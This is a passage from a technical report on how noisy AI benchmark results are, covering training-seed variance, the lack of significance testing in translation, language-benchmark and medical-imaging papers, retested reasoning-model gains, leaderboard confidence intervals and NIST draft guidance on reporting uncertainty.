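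The result shows that the measurement is repeatable. On the same five tasks, the 95% margins from resampling the items ranged from 2.3 to 7.6 points, and neither figure includes training noise. Bhat and colleagues state that their seed variance is not a basis for deciding whether two models differ. But readers who see only the label "seed variance" could mistake it for what Madaan and colleagues measured under the same name.

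### What separates stable from unstable training

Scores from repeated training runs can vary modestly around a typical value, or an occasional run can fail. The image generators mostly show modest variation, and their scores roughly follow a normal curve. In each of the two fine-tuning studies, two runs scored similarly and one scored much lower, which looks more like occasional failure, though three runs are too few to be sure. A small set of runs can easily miss failures. If one run in ten fails, a set of three will contain no failures 73% of the time.

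The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is one known cause of failure. At the highest rate Dufour and colleagues tried, three of ten runs of their smallest generator and one of ten runs of their largest failed. That rate also gave the best average FID before they tuned guidance. A developer who tried each rate once could easily have chosen that rate without seeing a failure.

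Longer training made Jordan's classifiers almost equally good, but the image generators kept a relative spread of 1% to 2% throughout. Dufour and colleagues attribute this spread to the fresh noise at every training step, which doesn't diminish as training continues. The noise can't be the whole explanation, because changing only the initial weights produced two thirds of the usual spread.

Stability also depends on the score. The same pretrained models varied more on MMLU when choosing a letter than when choosing the answer's text, and the Greek models varied in accuracy but not in language. A developer therefore has to check the score that a claim relies on. Wang's check on small models trained with different seeds would show whether seeds alone produce significant differences on that score.

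The developer of a frontier model can measure fine-tuning noise directly by repeating fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights. Estimates of pretraining noise are still extrapolated from smaller models, because none of these studies repeated pretraining at the scale of a frontier language model. In the image generators, relative spread did not decrease with model size.

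## Surveys of published comparisons and current reporting practice

Most published comparisons of models report no confidence interval or significance test. Surveys in machine translation, language understanding and medical imaging have all found this, and also that many reported gains are small for the size of the test sets used. Such surveys can show that a claim lacks support, but finding out whether it is false requires rerunning the comparison. When researchers did that for mathematical reasoning, some gains disappeared and others remained.

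### Machine translation: fewer tests over time

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2010 to 2020 and recorded whether each tested any difference in scores for significance. The share that did peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. One tested comparison was enough for a paper to count, so the share could include papers that left many other comparisons untested. It also missed papers that ran a test without mentioning it.

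Nearly all the papers reported BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, and 74% used no other measure. Authors who ran no significance test usually judged a difference in scores by its size. Marie and colleagues showed how this can mislead by replacing the last sentence of a system's Japanese-to-English output with one token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the difference was not significant under a paired bootstrap test. About 37% of bootstrap replicates omit any given sentence, and the two outputs were identical in the replicates that omitted the altered one.

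A statistically significant difference can also favor the worse system if the metric is a poor measure of quality. In a 2020 translation contest, one system led another by 1.1 BLEU points, a significant difference. The second system scored slightly higher on another automatic metric, and human judges ranked it first.

In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of machine-translation papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers. Copying avoids rerunning the competing system, but a paired test is impossible without that system's translations. The scores also may not be comparable. Marie and colleagues raised the BLEU score of one unchanged system from 25.5 to 27.8 by splitting the text into words differently. In 38.5% of papers from those two years, the competing systems had also used different data. Marie and colleagues write that the conclusions of such papers "may be valid", although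 the evaluations cannot support them.

### Language benchmarks: small tests and small gains

A missing significance test matters less if the test set is large enough to make the result obvious. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and checked whether its test sets are that large. They gathered 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers. They used the predictions of ten strong models to estimate how often two competing models disagree, because the power formula for paired comparisons requires that rate.

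| Test | Items | Average claimed gain, in points | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

On the three smallest tests, the average claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect. The claimed gains were over earlier, weaker models, whereas the last column refers to comparisons with the best model of May 2020, so Card and colleagues expected later gains to be smaller still. They suggested no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

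Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that about 51% of the reported improvements would have passed one. The estimate uses predicted rates of disagreement, so it applies to the papers as a group and doesn't show which improvements would have failed.

Comparisons by human raters had less statistical power. In 41 papers from a 2019 conference, 69% of the experiments had people rate 100 items or fewer, usually with three ratings per item. In simulations with typical variation between raters, that design had adequate power to detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. About a third of the experiments did not report how many ratings each item received, which makes it hard to repeat the power calculation.

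### Medical imaging: one paper in 221

Medical imaging has smaller test sets and higher stakes. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, examined all 221 papers on outlining organs, tumours and other structures at MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. Although 83% of the papers claimed to outperform the previous best method, more than half reported no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals.

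Christodoulou and colleagues reconstructed the missing intervals for the 77 papers that gave enough information. Using results from an earlier competition, they fitted a curve that predicts the standard deviation of the overlap score from its average. They checked the curve against 56 other competitions, where it gave interval widths close to the true ones. The typical interval was 0.03 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the typical lead of the best method over the second best was 0.01. In 65% of papers, the second-best method's score lay inside the best method's interval.

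That last figure is a rough guide to how many leads are doubtful, though Christodoulou and colleagues intended it only as a warning about how precisely each score was known. Checking whether one method's score lies inside the other's interval is equivalent to a paired test if the two methods' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across images. If the correlation is higher, some leads that fail this check would be significant in a paired test.

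In a second study, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined the comparisons themselves and added 126 papers on classifying images, for 347 in total. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the outlining papers tested for significance. For each paper with enough data, the study estimated the probability that the top-ranked method was no better than the runner-up. The papers did not report how closely the methods' results agreed, so the study used typical values from other datasets. Assuming higher or lower agreement did not change the overall conclusion.

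| Probability that the top method is no better | Classification papers | Outlining papers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Above 30% | 58% | 25% |

In the typical classification paper, the best model led by one percentage point on a test set of 500 images. If the two models disagreed as often as A and B, there would be a 25% probability that the leader is no better. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that a one-point lead is convincing only with at least eight times as many images, or about 4,000.

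### Unsupported does not mean false

The 86% is roughly the share of papers whose lead would fail a one-sided test at the 5% level, not the share of claims that are false. The calculation starts from a prior that favours neither method, so the probability is close to a one-sided p-value.

The same figures limit how many of the leads can be false. The probability that any one paper's lead is false cannot exceed 50%, because the top-ranked method did score higher. If 58% of classification papers have a probability between 30% and 50%, another 28% between 5% and 30%, and the rest below 5%, then the expected share of false leads is between 19% and 38%. For outlining papers it is between 9% and 23%. Most of the leading methods would therefore be better than the runner-up, even if only slightly. Christodoulou and colleagues go further and suggest that many new methods bring no benefit.

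The true shares could be higher, because the calculation assumes that nobody chose a model by its test score and that no test images leaked into training. A prior concentrated on tiny differences between methods would also move every probability closer to 50%. The calculation also treats the trained models as fixed, although the papers propose training methods. Bouthillier and colleagues found that, on other tasks, the average published improvement was only about twice the standard deviation of a single score.

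### Reasoning gains under repeated testing

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reran comparisons of models that other groups had trained to solve mathematics problems, using the same software and similar hardware for all the models and the best settings for each. They ran each model ten times on the short competition tests. Two of these, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have 30 problems each, so one problem changes a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

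They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs of one model on the short tests. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation for independent answers to 30 problems cannot exceed about 9 points. In their main results, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 was mostly between 3 and 8 points, which is still larger than many of the gains that papers report.

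Several of the models are versions of the same small base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The table shows their average gains over the base model. The z-scores are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, and account only for answer noise.

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024, in points | z | Gain on AIME 2025, in points | z |
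|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.7 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but these disappeared. DeepScaleR's gains held up on both sets of problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR is the only one of these models with a robust improvement.

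They are probably too harsh on FastCuRL. They read its smaller gain on the 2025 problems as a sign of overfitting to older tests, but that gain is still above the usual threshold, and the drop in gain from 7.6 to 4.7 points has a z-score of only 1.0. They also plot the new models' gains against the spread of the base model's single runs. An average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run, so a gain can be real even if it lies within that spread.

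Other kinds of training improved scores in the same retest. Reinforcement learning raised the MATH500 score of one 7-billion-parameter model, which had no earlier reasoning training, from 64% to 79%. OpenThinker, which was trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from.

Running a model repeatedly on the same 30 problems does not reduce item noise, the uncertainty that comes from which problems were chosen. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 is a difference of about two and a half problems. Its similar lead on the 2025 problems is better evidence of general skill than any number of extra runs on the 2024 problems would be. Each model in the table also comes from a single training run, so the retest cannot show how reliably its training recipe works.

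### How developers and leaderboards report scores

Hochlehnert and colleagues also recorded how developers obtained their original AIME 2024 scores. Of the 20 open models with a stated number of attempts per problem, seven used 64 attempts, three used one, and the others used between 4 and 32. With one attempt per problem, a model that solves 9 of the 30 problems has a Wilson interval of 17% to 48%. The maximum answer length also varied, from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, which can change the score. Scores copied into one table may therefore not be comparable, as with the BLEU scores that translation researchers copied.

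Meta's Llama 3 report gives confidence intervals, but Miller found that those for fractional scores were too wide and those for reading tests were probably too narrow. Wang adds that each interval describes a single model's score. On coding tests such as HumanEval, the report's margin of error is about 7 points. If a reader treats two such scores as independent, the gap between them must be about 10 points (7 × √2) to be significant, and many of the gaps in the report are smaller. With a paired comparison, a gap of about 7 points would usually be enough. Meta could have published paired intervals without running any model again.

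Terminal-Bench's intervals have a different flaw because they reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same command-line tasks. Suppose a model solves half of 100 tasks on average over five runs, and its variance divides between tasks and answers in the same proportion as for the typical model in Zhou and colleagues' study. The margin of error would be 2.2 points if it reflected repeated runs alone, but 8.7 points for tasks of this kind in general. METR and fev-bench avoid this problem by resampling the tasks too.

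The tests behind a leaderboard also change quickly. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, lists nine evaluations in the company's current main index, including Terminal-Bench 4.0. It lists AIME 2025, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests. Published measurements of noise on those older tests may not apply to their replacements, which differ in length and format.

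### A humanoid robot test, recomputed

In November 2026, the same company published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*. Language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, with ten scored scenes per task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

If the episodes were independent, the Wilson interval for the model's success rate would run from 51% to 70%. Under Wang's rule for paired comparisons, another model tested on the same scenes would have to score about ten percentage points lower for the difference to be significant.

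But the ten scenes for one task are probably related, because a model that cannot do a task in one room is likely to fail in the next. If the correlation between scenes of the same task is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, and the standard error rises from 4.9 points to 9.4. With only ten tasks, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.26, so the interval becomes about 40% to 82%. The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but an analyst could estimate the correlation from the number of successes on each task.

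The wider interval applies to household and industrial tasks in general. For these ten tasks alone, differences between tasks do not add uncertainty, so with the same correlation the interval would shrink slightly, to about 53% to 69%.

Results within a task may also be related because each model practises before the scored episodes. It practises every task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. A useful discovery during practice could raise the success rate in all ten scenes of that task, much as a lucky training seed affects every item on a test. Artificial Analysis would have to repeat the practice to measure this variation, because running more scored scenes with the same notes would not reveal it.

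### What official bodies ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects companies to report more than the MICCAI papers did. André and colleagues write that the agency requires confidence intervals in submissions for approval of AI-enabled devices. Christodoulou and colleagues describe this as a recommendation, and cite both general guidance and federal regulations for particular kinds of image-analysis software. The difference matters to companies because regulations are binding, while FDA guidance generally is not. MICCAI's own checklist also includes reporting variation, for example with error bars.

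For language models, the closest equivalent is voluntary guidance on running automated benchmarks, which NIST released in draft as AI 800-2 in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems, and was open for comment until the end of March. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers.

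Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft on two sources of variation, the random sampling of answers (answer noise) and the hypothetical sampling of test items (item noise). NIST also warns in the draft that an analysis may leave out variation from prompt format or the task environment. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers more advanced methods, such as mixed-effects models.

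The draft treats the number of attempts per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers want it to require several attempts. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks has the same accuracy as one that fails each task 30% of the time. A company can avoid using the first agent for the tasks it fails, but it cannot predict when the second will fail. In their own study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the researchers ran each task five times.

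Five attempts are enough to expose large inconsistencies. An agent with a 70% chance of success on a task would pass all five only 17% of the time. Five attempts are less useful for finding rare failures, since an agent with a 95% chance would pass all five 77% of the time. Repeated attempts also do little to make up for having few tasks. An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants a precise average over many kinds of work may do better to add tasks. This is a good reason for NIST to leave the number of attempts open.

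### Is sparse reporting defensible?

Many authors consider error bars unnecessary. Christodoulou and colleagues cite a review of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 36% of the papers, authors judged error bars "not applicable" to their results. The main arguments against error bars are that computing them takes too many resources and that some differences between models are too large to doubt.

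An interval over items takes seconds to compute from answers the researcher has already recorded, so cost is a poor reason to omit it. A paired comparison is just as quick if both models' answers are available. Repeating a short test is often affordable too. Ten runs on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 require 300 answers, fewer than one run on MATH500. Repeats are much more expensive for agents whose tasks cost hundreds of dollars each.

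A better argument for omitting a significance test is that some gaps are too large to need one. Nobody needs a test to see that OpenThinker's 30.5% on AIME 2024, averaged over ten runs, beats its starting model's 12.3% on those problems. On six of the nine benchmarks that Card and colleagues examined, the average claimed gain was larger than the smallest gain the benchmark could reliably detect. For right-or-wrong scores, a reader can check whether a gap is large enough from the two scores and the number of independent items, so a paper that reports a large gap and its item count has left out little. The size of a gap is less informative with BLEU, because one faulty sentence can account for nearly seven points.

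This defence does not apply to most of the medical papers, where the typical lead was one point. It also fails when a gap is large compared with item noise but small compared with training noise. Measuring training noise requires retraining, the only step for which cost is a serious obstacle. In Jordan's experiments, BERT-Large's test scores on MRPC had a standard deviation of 2.24 points between training runs. Two runs of the same method would therefore differ by more than six points about 5% of the time, while the average gain papers claimed on MRPC was 0.6 points.
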